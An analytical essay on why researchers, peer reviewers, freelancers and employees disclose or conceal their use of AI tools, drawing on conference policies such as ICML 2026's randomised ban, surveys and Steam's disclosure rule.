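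These figures put a lower limit on the disclosure rate, even though nobody knows how many authors used AI. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mention using AI to edit the text, which means about 62% of all submissions disclosed at least that use. Papers written with AI can't outnumber total submissions, so at least 62% of them disclosed some AI use. He and Bu's ratio implies a disclosure rate of 2.5%.

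However, ICLR authors mostly disclosed the uses of AI that their colleagues thought least needed disclosing. Only 16.1% of the ICLR statements mention writing or editing code, and 2.1% mention generating synthetic data. Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it was to disclose AI use for 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 (unnecessary) to 5 (always necessary). Generating synthetic data scored highest, at 4.02, while editing for readability scored below 2.5.

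Polishing may be the most common use, as Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest, but the same pattern would appear if authors were avoiding more damaging admissions. One statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions, and shared authors did not explain the repetition. In it, authors state that an LLM helped only with the writing and had no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. That could be true of all 95 papers, but because the statement was copied, it is weak evidence of how any of the authors used an LLM.

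### Other reasons for silence

Avi Staiman, who trains researchers to use AI responsibly, thinks fear is the main reason authors don't disclose AI use. In The Scholarly Kitchen, he writes that several editors and reviewers handle each submission, and one with a low opinion of AI may be enough to get it rejected. That gives the least influential authors the most reason to keep quiet. Staiman, who owns a company that sells services to authors, reports a surge in requests to remove traces of AI from their texts.

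Forgetfulness or confusing forms don't easily explain those requests, since someone who forgot to add a statement wouldn't pay to disguise the text. However, Staiman says that some of these customers fear failing an AI detection test. They may wrongly believe they face a sanction, in which case a clear statement that AI is allowed could help. His customers and trainees are also not a random sample of authors.

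A simpler explanation is that many authors think their AI use is too trivial to mention. Staiman met one researcher who doesn't report AI help with any task he could have done himself. A survey of 777 researchers by Yusuf and colleagues (2025) suggests that some stay silent because they have decided the use was appropriate, or because AI has become a normal tool. The low score for editing in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey fits this explanation. Such people aren't afraid to admit using AI and don't see their silence as dishonest.

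People may also stay silent because disclosure forms are unclear. The AI policies of four major computing societies do not specify which details a disclosure should contain. Authors may also overlook the AI built into their word processor or forget what it contributed. Zindulka and colleagues found that, a week after working with AI, people often misremembered whether they or the AI had come up with an idea.

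Ahmetoglu and colleagues tried to improve the disclosure form. They asked 31 academics to write a disclosure statement without help and then with DAISY, a questionnaire that goes through possible uses of AI and drafts the statement. The DAISY statements were more complete and on average 127 characters longer, and the academics felt no less comfortable with them. This suggests that some omissions come from bad forms. But all the participants had agreed to write a statement, so the study can't show whether a better form would persuade authors who currently write none.

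Finally, authors may stay silent because nothing happens to them if they do. Staiman says some authors know that publishers don't check carefully. Weak enforcement can't be the whole explanation, though, because many ICLR authors disclosed without much enforcement.

A journal could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If it hid the statements from reviewers, authors who feared the reviewers' opinion would disclose more, while those who thought their use trivial would not change. Mohapatra and Pruthi similarly propose hiding disclosures of language help during review, because these can reveal that an author isn't a native English speaker and expose the paper to bias.

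### Making authors answer for the result

Staiman proposes in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* that publishers stop asking about most AI use if authors won't disclose it. Authors would not have to declare AI use in brainstorming, drafting, editing or translation. They would still declare it in data cleaning, statistics and code, where it affects whether others can reproduce the results, but they would choose from a list of tasks instead of describing their whole workflow. They would also sign a statement taking full responsibility for the data, analyses and interpretations, whatever tools they used.

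Sanctions would depend on the result. Undeclared AI help with writing would not be punished unless there was evidence of deception. Minor errors would lead to a correction, and fabricated data to a retraction. Staiman also wants publishers to say plainly that they won't reject papers for using AI. One reader of his earlier article went further, arguing that since authors are responsible for every word, it doesn't matter whether they used AI.

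Ending the duty to disclose the most common uses of AI would remove the disclosure penalty for them. An author who had a chatbot draft the discussion section would no longer break a rule by staying silent, but readers would know no more about the paper than before. That may be fine for a publisher who cares only about reliable results, but it doesn't help a hiring committee that wants to know how well a candidate writes.

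Authors also can't be held responsible for errors that nobody finds. Staiman concedes, in reply to another reader, that even good reviewers will miss some mistakes and manipulations that AI makes possible. Reviewers can at least use a disclosure to decide where to look.

Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, treats disclosure and accountability as separate duties, so that meeting one doesn't excuse an author from the other. Mirończuk also separates them, because a complete list of what a model did doesn't show that the author understands the resulting claims and can defend them. Mirończuk still wants authors to document AI use that materially changes code, data or a research procedure.

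A declaration of responsibility may not be worth much more than a disclosure. In Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey, 71% of computer scientists wanted AI statements to include one, but only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP statements did. The paragraph that appeared in 95 submissions included one, so the declaration of "full responsibility" was worded identically in all 95.

### What differs in mathematics

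The share of mathematics preprints (papers that authors post online, often before journal review) acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

In *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, checked all 152 preprints submitted in two fields during one week in September for AI statements. Of these, 85 had no statement, 6 reported no AI use, 8 reported using it only for things like language, typesetting and figures, and 53 reported using it for the mathematics itself. By the same reasoning as for ICLR, at least 40% of the papers with AI use disclosed it. Of the papers that disclosed AI use, 87% admitted the kind that matters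 most to a mathematician's reputation, whereas the computer scientists mostly admitted to polishing.

The rapid rise since April is hard to reconcile with the idea that stigma keeps most people silent wherever AI is allowed. It doesn't prove that mathematicians became more candid, because they may have been using AI more.

One likely difference is that a mathematician can check whether a proof is correct without trusting its author. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, therefore holds that the standard of correctness should be the same with or without AI. The people in Atlassian's experiment, by contrast, had to guess how much effort and judgement went into an email, and the AI note affected their guess.

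Guo would subtract from an author's credit every part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, "even if a human happened to perform that component manually". Authors would then gain nothing by hiding the AI's role, because they would lose credit for that part either way. If mathematicians judged each other like this, the disclosure penalty D would be close to zero. But this is only a proposal, and a hiring committee that doesn't know what AI can reproduce may still reward authors who stay silent.

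Mathematicians have also discussed the question openly, and several have asked their colleagues to disclose AI use. A post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) argued in May that a researcher who solves a problem with a publicly released model should disclose the model's role but needn't list its makers as authors. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which calls for action on the problems that AI creates for mathematical research. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosure, and begins by listing what GPT-5.6 Sol did for the essay. Some publishers are only now moving to require disclosure. Springer told the editorial board on which De Bie serves that it would make AI statements obligatory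 by the end of 2026, after much of the rise had already happened.

Checkable proofs can't fully explain the rise in disclosure, because disclosure also seems to have risen in biology. Abrishami found in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using an LLM. He and Bu's 0.43% isn't directly comparable, since it covers only help with writing and stops in early 2025, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that admitting AI use has become more normal across science. Schilke and Reimann had left open whether the penalty would fade as AI became common.

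After recording what each preprint contained, De Bie also emailed its authors individually, about 300 people in all, asking them to disclose any AI use or state that there had been none. By the time of writing, 33 replies had arrived. Several authors promised to add a statement in their next revision, while some refused to name the model they had used. Those who agreed to add a statement after a polite email were probably not hiding anything out of fear, and may not have thought that anyone wanted to know.

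## Whether reviewers admitted more AI use when some was allowed

The organisers of the 2026 ICML conference ran an outright ban and limited permission side by side, and assigned some reviewers to one or the other at random. This comes closer to a test than evidence from journals that allow AI use, which can't show what the same authors would have disclosed under a ban. Kim and colleagues measured the reviewers' AI use with a text classifier and an anonymous survey. The two measures differ most for reviewers under the ban.

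### How reviewers came under each rule

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain why they and the other organisers abandoned a single rule. In a small survey of past reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited permission, so either rule alone would have alienated many volunteers. About 70% of past reviewers had said they were likely to use LLMs for polishing, and the organisers chose to allow it even though they knew this would rule out some detection tools.

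Reviewers with limited permission could not ask an LLM to judge the paper in any way, summarise it, or suggest questions for the authors. On its policy page, ICML suggests that reviewers read the paper with the LLM's help, write down the paper's strengths and weaknesses on their own, and go back to the LLM only to polish the wording.

Neither rule required reviewers to disclose AI use, and the review form had no box for reporting it. Each reviewer had to check a box affirming that they had "fully complied" with their assigned rule, and the form warned that any deviation could lead to the rejection of their own papers. A reviewer who had broken the rule therefore couldn't submit a review without making a false statement.

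For 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers, the authors required reviewers to work under the ban. Of the 16,824 reviewers asked, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred limited permission and 49.9% would accept either. Anyone who required the ban for their own paper also had to accept it as a reviewer, so some people may have agreed to it because they wanted human reviews of their own work, not because they meant to review without AI.

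Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, stress that nobody who strongly preferred limited permission ended up under the ban. As a result, roughly 5,700 of the 6,600 reviewers under limited permission had asked for it. A comparison of the two full groups is therefore mostly between people who wanted to use AI and people who didn't want to or didn't mind.

Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting reviewers who would accept either rule and whose assigned papers all allowed limited AI use. They randomly assigned 1,008 of these reviewers to the ban and 912 to limited permission. Reviewers with no strong preference may not be typical, but the two groups should be similar to each other.

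### How much the ban reduced AI use

The earlier figures for human-written reviews, 48.2% under the ban and 35.4% under limited permission, are based on 500 reviews from each randomised group, all of papers that both groups had reviewed. Pangram labelled the other 51.8% and 64.6% as AI-generated or mixed. The ban therefore reduced detectable AI use by 12.8 percentage points, or about a fifth, compared with limited permission.

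The true reduction was probably larger, because Pangram probably missed more AI use under limited permission than under the ban. Limited permission allowed reviewers to polish their reviews with AI and to have an LLM explain the paper to them. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram classified 74.7% of AI-polished reviews as human-written, and an LLM that only explains a paper may leave nothing in the review to detect.

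Reviewers' preferences mattered almost as much as the rule. Among reviewers who had asked for the ban, 59.0% of reviews passed as human-written, compared with 47.4% among those under the ban who would have accepted either rule. Among reviewers who had asked for limited permission, 29.0% passed. Comparing only the reviewers who asked for each rule gives a gap of 30 points, and a reader could easily attribute all of it to the rule.

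The organisers hoped that reviewers who opted in to the ban would be more likely to keep to it. That seems to have been true, but about 41% of their reviews still showed signs of AI use.

The rule made almost no difference to the acceptance rate. Kim and colleagues also moved a random 10% of the papers whose authors allowed either rule to the ban. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the ban and 26.5% of the rest. Reviews under limited permission were 5.5–7% longer. Similar acceptance rates don't prove that the decisions were equally good, but they give a conference little reason to choose a rule for its effect on decisions.

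### What reviewers admitted in the survey

In July 2026, more than two months after the decisions, ICML's programme chairs sent out the anonymous survey, and 1,311 reviewers answered. Of the 732 who said they had been under the ban, 165 (22.5%) reported using an LLM, compared with 91.5% of the 425 who said they had been under limited permission.

Of the 425 reviewers under limited permission, 155 (36.5%) also admitted at least one forbidden use. About 24% had used an LLM to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. Another 41% had used one to check technical correctness, which the rule didn't clearly allow or forbid, so more reviewers would count as violators under a stricter reading. Reviewers who admitted doubtful uses often blamed their workload, which was a problem under either rule.

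At face value, reviewers were four times as likely to admit AI use when some was allowed. The difference in reported use was much larger than the difference Pangram detected.

| Measure | Outright ban | Limited permission | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who reported using an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% | 69 points |
| Reviews with signs of AI, randomised reviewers | 51.8% | 64.6% | 12.8 points |
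| Reviews with signs of AI, all reviewers (estimate) | about 50% | about 70% | about 20 points |

The estimate for all reviewers combines Pangram's results for each preference group with the number of reviewers in that group. Comparing the survey with this estimate is fairer because the survey went to all reviewers, not just the randomised ones.

Under limited permission, the share of reviewers who reported AI use was higher than the share of reviews with signs of it, as expected, because many permitted uses leave no trace. The survey figure should also have been higher under the ban, but it was less than half of Pangram's. Many reviewers under the ban probably concealed their use, even in an anonymous survey.

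The survey counts reviewers and Pangram counts reviews, but this difference doesn't explain the mismatch. Reviewers wrote about five reviews each, and anyone who used an LLM for just one of them should have answered yes. If everyone writes the same number of reviews, the share of reviewers who used AI at least once can't be lower than the share of reviews that contain it.

The respondents who didn't say which rule they had been under don't account for the difference either. There were 154 of them, and subtracting the other groups from the total shows that 108 reported using an LLM. Even if all 108 had been under the ban, only 32.5% of the respondents under it would have admitted AI use. The survey also left out reviewers whom ICML had already caught, but including them would raise the 22.5% only to about 26%.

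Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. One is that respondents were unusually obedient. Only about 7% of reviewers took part, and those who had broken the ban had good reason to ignore the invitation. Reviewers with ICML's top award made up 41% of respondents but only 25% of all reviewers. Kim and colleagues corrected for awards, which raised reported use under the ban only to 23.3%, but they couldn't correct for obedience. Responses to the organisers' earlier survey were a poor guide to later behaviour. About half of the 74 respondents, out of 500 past reviewers invited, said that as authors they would require the ban, but authors later required it for only 29.4% of papers.

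Pangram may also make more mistakes on new reviews than it did in tests. Saha and colleagues tested it on human-written reviews that were at least nine years old, and researchers who now read AI text every day may have picked up some of its phrasing. ICML also exempted grammar checkers, so a reviewer whose checker had rewritten a few sentences could honestly deny using an LLM. Saha and colleagues found that Grammarly-style edits rarely led to an "AI-generated" label, but Kim and colleagues counted "mixed" labels as signs of AI too.

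Under-reporting still seems likely to explain much of the gap, because respondents under the ban had particular reason to distrust the promise of anonymity. The programme chairs who sent the survey had rejected hundreds of papers in March for the same offence covered in the survey.

The answers from area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, fit this explanation. ICML's instructions forbid area chairs to use generative AI "in any form", but Kim and colleagues write that area chairs received no specific guidance on LLMs, so either many people overlooked the ban or ICML added it late. In the survey, 75 of 160 area chairs (46.9%) reported using an LLM, about twice the share among reviewers under the ban. People may find it easier to admit breaking a rule they hadn't noticed, although area chairs may also have used LLMs more than those reviewers did.

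### What reviewers risked by staying silent

Reviewers told ICML under their own names that they had complied, whatever they admitted anonymously, and some were heavily penalized for it. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues had warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their papers rejected.

In March 2026, ICML's organisers announced that they had found LLM use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under the ban. They detected it with hidden markers in the papers, and a person checked every case. Agarwal and colleagues stress that these reviewers had agreed not to use LLMs. ICML deleted the reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool for using an LLM in more than half of their reviews. Each submission had to nominate one of its authors as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing for this reason. ICML rejected the 497 papers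 linked to them, including those with co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

About 10,700 main-track reviewers worked under the ban, so the risk of being caught can be roughly estimated. If at least half of them used an LLM, as Pangram's results suggest, ICML caught at most one in ten of those who did. If far fewer did, as the survey suggests, it caught nearly one in five. Neither risk is high enough to make confessing the better choice in the earlier model of disclosure.

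ICML's policy also offers no leniency to reviewers who confess. Agarwal and colleagues thank some reviewers for writing to acknowledge their violations, but those messages came after the organisers had acted. They show that some people will accept responsibility after being caught, which is a much weaker form of honesty than confessing beforehand.

Reviewers who were allowed limited AI use had less to fear. The same markers appeared in about 2.9% of their reviews, compared with 1.5% under the ban, and ICML took no action. It could hardly have acted on the markers alone, because a reviewer who gave an LLM the paper while polishing a review might have picked them up without breaking the rule. A reviewer who had an LLM write the whole review therefore faced almost no risk from this test, although ICML could still punish invented content or poor reviews.

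Covert checks could also affect how open reviewers are about using AI. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS used similar markers in 2026 to enforce a rule that allows chatbots for background research but forbids uploading papers to them. Sören Auer, a NeurIPS reviewer, objects in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) that the organisers are "treating your reviewers as suspects". Nihar Shah, who led the checks at ICML, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of receiving copied AI reviews. Neither offers evidence on whether the checks make reviewers more or less candid.

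### Which rule led to more false statements

Nearly everyone who admitted a violation in the survey must also have told ICML that they had complied. The exceptions would be people who broke the rule only after submitting their reviews, for example while discussing a paper with other reviewers. False statements were therefore more common under limited permission, according to the survey, at up to 36.5% of reviewers compared with 22.5% under the ban.

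Pangram's results suggest the opposite. Under the ban, almost any AI use in a review is a violation, so if about half of the reviews contained some, about half of the statements were false. Pangram's results can't be used to calculate a matching figure for limited permission, because that rule allowed polishing and AI use wasn't always a violation. Reviewers under limited permission may also have understated their forbidden uses in the survey, so nobody knows which rule led more reviewers to lie.

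The evidence on use favors supporters of a ban. The random assignment shows that the ban reduced LLM use, probably by more than Pangram could detect. Over a third of respondents under limited permission also admitted going beyond it, while at most 22.5% of those under the ban admitted the same uses. The policies may not explain that difference, because most people under limited permission had asked for it and might have used LLMs just as heavily under a ban.

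Supporters of limited permission can reply that most detectable AI use continued despite a ban that every reviewer had accepted and that ICML enforced with unusual severity. They can also say that reviewers under limited permission talked about AI more freely. Of the 389 who reported using an LLM, 155 volunteered that they had done something forbidden, so some people admit more than the permitted use. But these admissions were anonymous, and ICML had punished nobody in the limited-permission group on the basis of the markers. The same reviewers might have disclosed less on a form with their name on it.

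The study provides little evidence about stigma, because reviewers under limited permission never had to tell anyone who knew their name that they had used an LLM. They therefore never faced the loss of trust that keeps some authors from disclosing AI use.

### A better test

ICLR required its 2026 reviewers to say if they had used an LLM, but there was no second group under a ban to compare them with. PREreview, a platform where researchers review preprints, allows AI help if the reviewer declares it. Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, reports that some people declare their AI use properly but publish several reviews very quickly, while others post reviews that seem to be AI-written without declaring anything. Permission has evidently not been enough to end undeclared use, and PREreview wants a policy that makes AI use clear "without being punitive".

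NeurIPS is running an experiment that should measure actual AI use more accurately. It randomly assigns consenting reviewers, paper by paper, to work without help, with an LLM built into the reviewing site, or with that LLM and more structured guidance. It logs everything they type and everything the LLM returns, so the researchers don't have to rely on reviewers' memory or honesty. But reviewers can still open another chatbot in a separate window, and people who volunteer for logging probably have less to hide than those who decline. The experiment also can't show how a ban affects disclosure, because the reviewers who work without help aren't under a ban with penalties.

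A more decisive experiment would keep ICML's random assignment but replace the compliance box with a required disclosure form, asking reviewers under both rules which of a list of tasks they had used an LLM for. The hidden markers would identify reviewers who had almost certainly used one, and the organisers could calculate what share of them disclosed it. At the rates ICML found, its two randomised groups would have produced about 80 marked reviews under the ban and 140 under limited permission, which is enough to detect a large difference in disclosure rates but not a small one.

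The organisers could add a third group who work under the ban but keep their papers if they confess before the decisions. If this group disclosed as much as the reviewers under limited permission, the conference could get the same disclosure through leniency, without allowing AI. The markers would still catch only careless users, who may be more or less honest than careful ones. The organisers would also need logs like those at NeurIPS, showing what each reviewer asked the LLM to do, to find out whether reviewers admit polishing while hiding something worse.

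## Whether workers hide AI use because it is banned

ICML's reviewers admitted AI use only anonymously, but freelancers have to decide what to tell clients who can end the contract or ask for a refund. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked freelancers what they would disclose under different rules. It is the closest available test of whether bans keep workers silent.

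### What freelancers would tell a client

Hwang and colleagues interviewed 41 freelancers from platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, and then surveyed 100. Next they surveyed 145 clients, who each supplied an AI policy, or wrote one if they had none, and said how much AI use they meant it to allow. In Study 3, the last stage, another 100 workers each read five of these policies, one from each of five categories that ran from no AI to full automation. For each policy, they said what they thought the client expected and what they would do themselves.

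The workers were more inclined to disclose AI use under policies that allowed it. Hwang and colleagues used the ban as the baseline in their statistical model, so each coefficient shows how much a more permissive policy added to the average disclosure score.

| Client's policy | Coefficient | Implied average score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI use | baseline | 0.64 |
| AI for minor tasks | +1.37 | 2.01 |
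| AI for major tasks | +1.44 | 2.08 |
| As much AI as possible | +1.65 | 2.29 |
| Full automation | +1.44 | 2.08 |

Most of the increase came from the first step. Allowing AI for minor tasks raised the score by 1.37, and the most encouraging policies added only another 0.28. If real clients saw the same effect, they could get most of the extra disclosure by permitting a few small uses. (The rows for major tasks and full automation are identical down to the standard errors, so one of them may be a copying error.)

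Hwang and colleagues explain the low score under a ban by saying that workers often took the ban as a reason to stay silent, because admitting AI use would only confirm that they had broken the rule. This explanation fits the model of the choice to disclose, but the paper does not report how many workers reasoned this way.

The scores are hard to interpret because Hwang and colleagues don't explain how they turned workers' answers into numbers. Workers could answer that they should disclose AI use proactively, that they should disclose it if asked, that they didn't need to disclose it, or that the question was "not applicable" because they shouldn't use AI at all. "Not applicable" probably counted as 0 and proactive disclosure as 3, because scoring only the first three answers, from 0 to 2 or from 1 to 3, couldn't produce averages of both 0.64 and 2.29.

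If "not applicable" was scored as 0 and every other answer as at least 1, the average of 0.64 for bans means that at least 36% of those answers were "not applicable". Someone who obeys a ban has nothing to disclose, yet this scale would rank them below someone who uses AI and says nothing. Part of the gap between bans and permission would then come from people who expected to follow the ban. Hwang and colleagues also label these coefficients as workers' interpretation of the client's requirements, but describe them in the text as willingness to disclose.

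Even a clean measure would have recorded only what participants said they would do. Nobody in Study 3 had secretly used AI on one of these jobs or stood to lose money by admitting it.

The interviews suggest that many freelancers don't mention using AI simply because clients don't ask. Of the 41 freelancers, 16 would disclose AI use only if the client raised it, 3 would never disclose it, and 5 disclosed it openly from the start. Another 8 decided case by case, and 9 disclosed it while assuring clients that AI had only helped and that they had kept control of the work. One freelancer thought announcing AI use was as odd as discussing with your boss which email program you use.

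Many freelancers also didn't think they were hiding anything by staying silent. In the surveys, 63.5% believed that clients could recognise AI use most of the time. One took a client's failure to object as "a silent 'yes'". Clients were much less sure, rating their own ability to tell at 3.11 out of 5.

Hwang and colleagues write that most workers were not withholding disclosure for fear of a client's reaction, but they later say that workers repeatedly feared punishment even for minor or permitted uses. Both statements could be true of different people, but a change in the rules would mainly help those who fear punishment. Clients could get an answer from the 16 passive freelancers by asking them, whatever the client's AI policy.

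Clients and workers also disagreed about when disclosure matters. Most clients who permitted AI for minor or major tasks thought disclosure unnecessary, while roughly half of the workers believed they would have to disclose it without being asked. Under a ban, clients wanted to be told about any violation, but workers were least inclined to disclose. Limited permission would thus give these clients more disclosures about uses they don't mind, but there is no sign that it would increase disclosure of uses they object to.

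### Why workers misread partial rules

Hwang and colleagues found that workers misunderstood limited permission more than bans. Workers overestimated how much AI use a client allowed by 0.74 standard deviations under "minor tasks" policies and by 0.38 under bans. They underestimated how much the most encouraging policies allowed, by 1.36 standard deviations for full automation. That was the largest error, but excessive caution doesn't lead anyone to break a rule.

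Workers also judged whether the policies allowed specific uses that clients had listed. Among the policies that permitted AI, they made the largest errors on the two partial ones, "minor tasks" and "major tasks".

One cause is that workers and clients mean different things by "minor". Both groups counted proofreading and grammar checks as minor. Workers also included drafting emails, but clients considered emails to customers major. All the clients considered generating ideas major, while many workers thought early brainstorming was minor.

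A freelancer who misreads the rule may still be honest about what she did. Suppose a client allows AI for minor tasks, and she has a chatbot draft an email to a customer because she thinks this is allowed. She has little reason to hide it, and if she mentions the email, the client will learn that she broke the rule. But if she writes only that she used AI "for minor tasks", the client may assume she means proofreading. Her statement then leaves out a forbidden use, though she didn't mean to hide it.

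Workers' interpretations varied widely under nearly every type of policy except an explicit ban. But some clients who said they allowed no AI had written policies that permitted it for administrative work or drafting, so a worker who "overestimated" what these clients allowed may have read the policy correctly. Workers who had dealt with explicit policies from other clients understood new ones better, which suggests that some of the confusion will fade with experience.

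### What surveys of secret AI use measure

Employee surveys reach many more people than Hwang and colleagues did, but most weren't designed to show why people hide AI use. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Their workplace findings come from a subset of more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Of the employees, 57% said they had avoided revealing their AI use or had presented AI-generated content as their own, a figure that includes people who had done so only rarely.

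A single total like this is compatible with almost any effect of a ban. Suppose one in ten of the AI users worked under a ban. The total would be 57% if 90% of those users and 53% of the other users concealed their AI use, which would support the claim that bans cause concealment. It would also be 57% if the figures were 30% and 60%, which would contradict that claim, or if people concealed AI use equally often under every rule.

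Surveys differ widely on how common secrecy is. SHRM's *AI in Workplace Is Like the Wild West Untamed* describes an early poll by the networking platform Fishbowl, in which only 32% of people who used AI at work said their boss knew. In Atlassian's 2026 survey, roughly three in four were open about their use. Workers may have become more candid as AI became normal, but the two surveys also differed in their questions and respondents. Atlassian's result doesn't contradict Gillespie and colleagues, since someone who is generally open may still have once passed off an AI-written paragraph as their own.

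For *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026), the software company PagerDuty surveyed 1,250 people at large companies in Australia, Japan, Britain and the United States, excluding IT and technology staff. Of the respondents who had used AI for work, 66% had used tools they believed company policy didn't allow.

The 66% figure probably includes people who broke the rules of companies that allowed some AI use, so it doesn't show how people behave under an outright ban. If a company provides one chatbot and forbids the others, employees who use another one break its rules, and 44% of respondents said they had used AI to get around the limits of approved tools.

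Workers can also break a rule without hiding that they did. In PagerDuty's survey, 48% of the rule-breakers said they had faced formal consequences such as a warning, and 53% had received informal feedback, so many employers evidently found out. MarketingProfs describes a survey of 1,003 employed Americans by the news site Cybernews, in which 59% used AI tools that their employer hadn't approved, but 57% said their direct manager knew about it and supported them. *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an MIT study that found employees using personal chatbot accounts at more than 90% of companies, often without approval. That figure is a poor guide to how many workers do this, since a few such employees may be enough for a company to be counted.

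PagerDuty did ask AI users why they might hide their use:

- 33% wanted to avoid scrutiny from managers.
- 30% mentioned restrictive company policies or the judgement of coworkers.
- 29% weren't sure whether their use was allowed.
- 29% said they wouldn't hide it.

People could evidently pick several answers, so these figures can't be added up, but they make it unlikely that bans are the main reason for secrecy. Permission would remove the worry about restrictive policies and, if the rule was clear, the uncertainty, but not the scrutiny. Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025) found in *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* that managers at a consulting firm undervalued analysts' work when they knew ChatGPT had contributed.

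Workers may hide AI use even where it is not banned, because they are uncertain about what is acceptable. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) describes office workers who conceal AI use because their organisation gives them no clear structures or social cues. The paper warns that this silence can become normal and leave the organisation unable to judge how much AI its staff use or to catch the resulting errors. Such an employer could try a clear rule that either permits limited use or bans AI outright.

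Most of PagerDuty's respondents (81%) also believed that leaders had different rules or got different treatment under the same ones. An employee who sees a director openly use a banned chatbot may not feel that hiding her own use is dishonest. In the model, this lowers L, the discomfort of lying, and letting staff use AI would not restore it if leaders still had wider privileges.

### Comparing workplaces with and without a ban

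Gillespie and colleagues compared workplaces with different rules, but they measured rule-breaking, not concealment. They looked at whether employees had used AI in ways that broke policies, such as putting sensitive company information into a public chatbot.

| What employees said about their employer's policy on generative AI | Share of employees | Share reporting such behaviour |
|---|---|---|
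| It bans generative AI | 6% | 67% |
| It guides the use of generative AI | 41% | 56% |
| There is no policy | 34% | 33% |
| They don't know | 19% | 38% |

Gillespie and colleagues say this suggests that bans may be ineffective, but the numbers could have other explanations. An employer may ban AI because staff have already uploaded customer data, in which case the violations caused the ban. Industries that handle a lot of confidential material may have both more bans and more opportunities for leaks. And employees can't easily break a policy that doesn't exist, which would help explain why workplaces without one have the lowest figure.

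The percentages also seem to cover only employees who use AI, so if a ban persuades the most obedient people to stop, they drop out of the calculation. Suppose two companies have 100 employees each. The first has a guiding policy, and 70 people use AI. If 56% of them break the rules, that makes 39 violators. The second has a ban, so only 30 people use AI. If 67% of them report violations, that makes 20 violators. The company with the ban has about half as many violators, even though its percentage is higher.

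Some evidence suggests that bans do stop people from using AI. In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 14% of the employees who never used AI at work said one reason was that AI tools were not approved or allowed. Since 27% of all employees never used AI, this group is about 4% of the workforce, which is not trivial when only 6% reported a ban. Yang and colleagues cite research by Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) that attributes low adoption of language models at work mainly to top-down restrictions.

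Accounting Today's *People say they'd use AI even if it was banned* describes a survey by the accounting firm EisnerAmper of 1,017 American desk workers with degrees who had used AI in the past year. Of these, 28.3% said they would keep using AI if their employer banned it, and another 14.5% said they might. The answers imply that a ban could stop more than half of current users, though headlines emphasised the 28%.

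These answers allow a rough estimate of hidden use. Of 100 people who use AI with permission, 28 to 43 would continue if their employer banned it, and in the worst case all of them would hide it. Permission would then lead to less hidden use only if more than 57 of the 100 disclosed their use, or more than 72 if only 28 would continue under a ban. Atlassian's three in four would be enough. In EisnerAmper's own survey, however, only 41% told their manager or sought permission before using AI, according to Security Magazine's *28% of Employees Would Use AI at Work Even if Banned* (2025). That would leave 59 hidden users, more than under the ban.

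The estimate is crude because it relies on what people say they would do, and they may underestimate how tempting AI would be near a deadline. Only 22% of EisnerAmper's respondents said their employer monitored AI use, and 11% said their employer blocked public chatbots, so most could ignore a ban without much risk. The estimate also leaves out people who would start using AI once it was allowed, which makes permission look better.

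Interviews give a better idea of who would keep using AI under a ban. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) covers blind and low-vision people who work in software. Some whose employers banned AI admitted using it secretly, and others said they would do so "under the radar" if they had to. AI did more than save them time. One explained that it was impractical in a meeting to keep switching windows with a series of key presses to find a chat message while everyone waited. An outright ban may therefore lead the people who most need AI to hide their use, when they would probably have been willing to explain why they need it.

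The same interviews show how managers can weaken a ban without changing it. One participant to whom other employees sometimes reported had "turned a blind eye" to AI use, and expected to continue as long as people used it responsibly and their work improved. Staff with a manager like this might talk about AI freely while the company's senior leaders still believe that nobody uses it. By the definition used here, telling a sympathetic manager counts as disclosure if that manager is responsible for enforcing the rule, but telling a colleague doesn't.

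Some participants worked for companies that allowed only certain approved models, and the researchers describe the result as "Limited Use, Selective Disclosure". But they interviewed too few people to show whether limited permission or a ban leads to more concealment overall.

### Steam's change of rule

A better comparison would follow one institution before and after it lifted a ban. Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, is close to such a case. In 2023 its owner, Valve, effectively refused games with AI-generated content. Since January 2024 it has accepted them but required developers to disclose the AI content on their store pages.

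In *Three years of AI on Steam*, the blogger fragwyz checked the store pages of all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. About 1% of games released before the change carry an AI disclosure, compared with about 7% of those released in February 2024 and about a third of those released by mid-2026.

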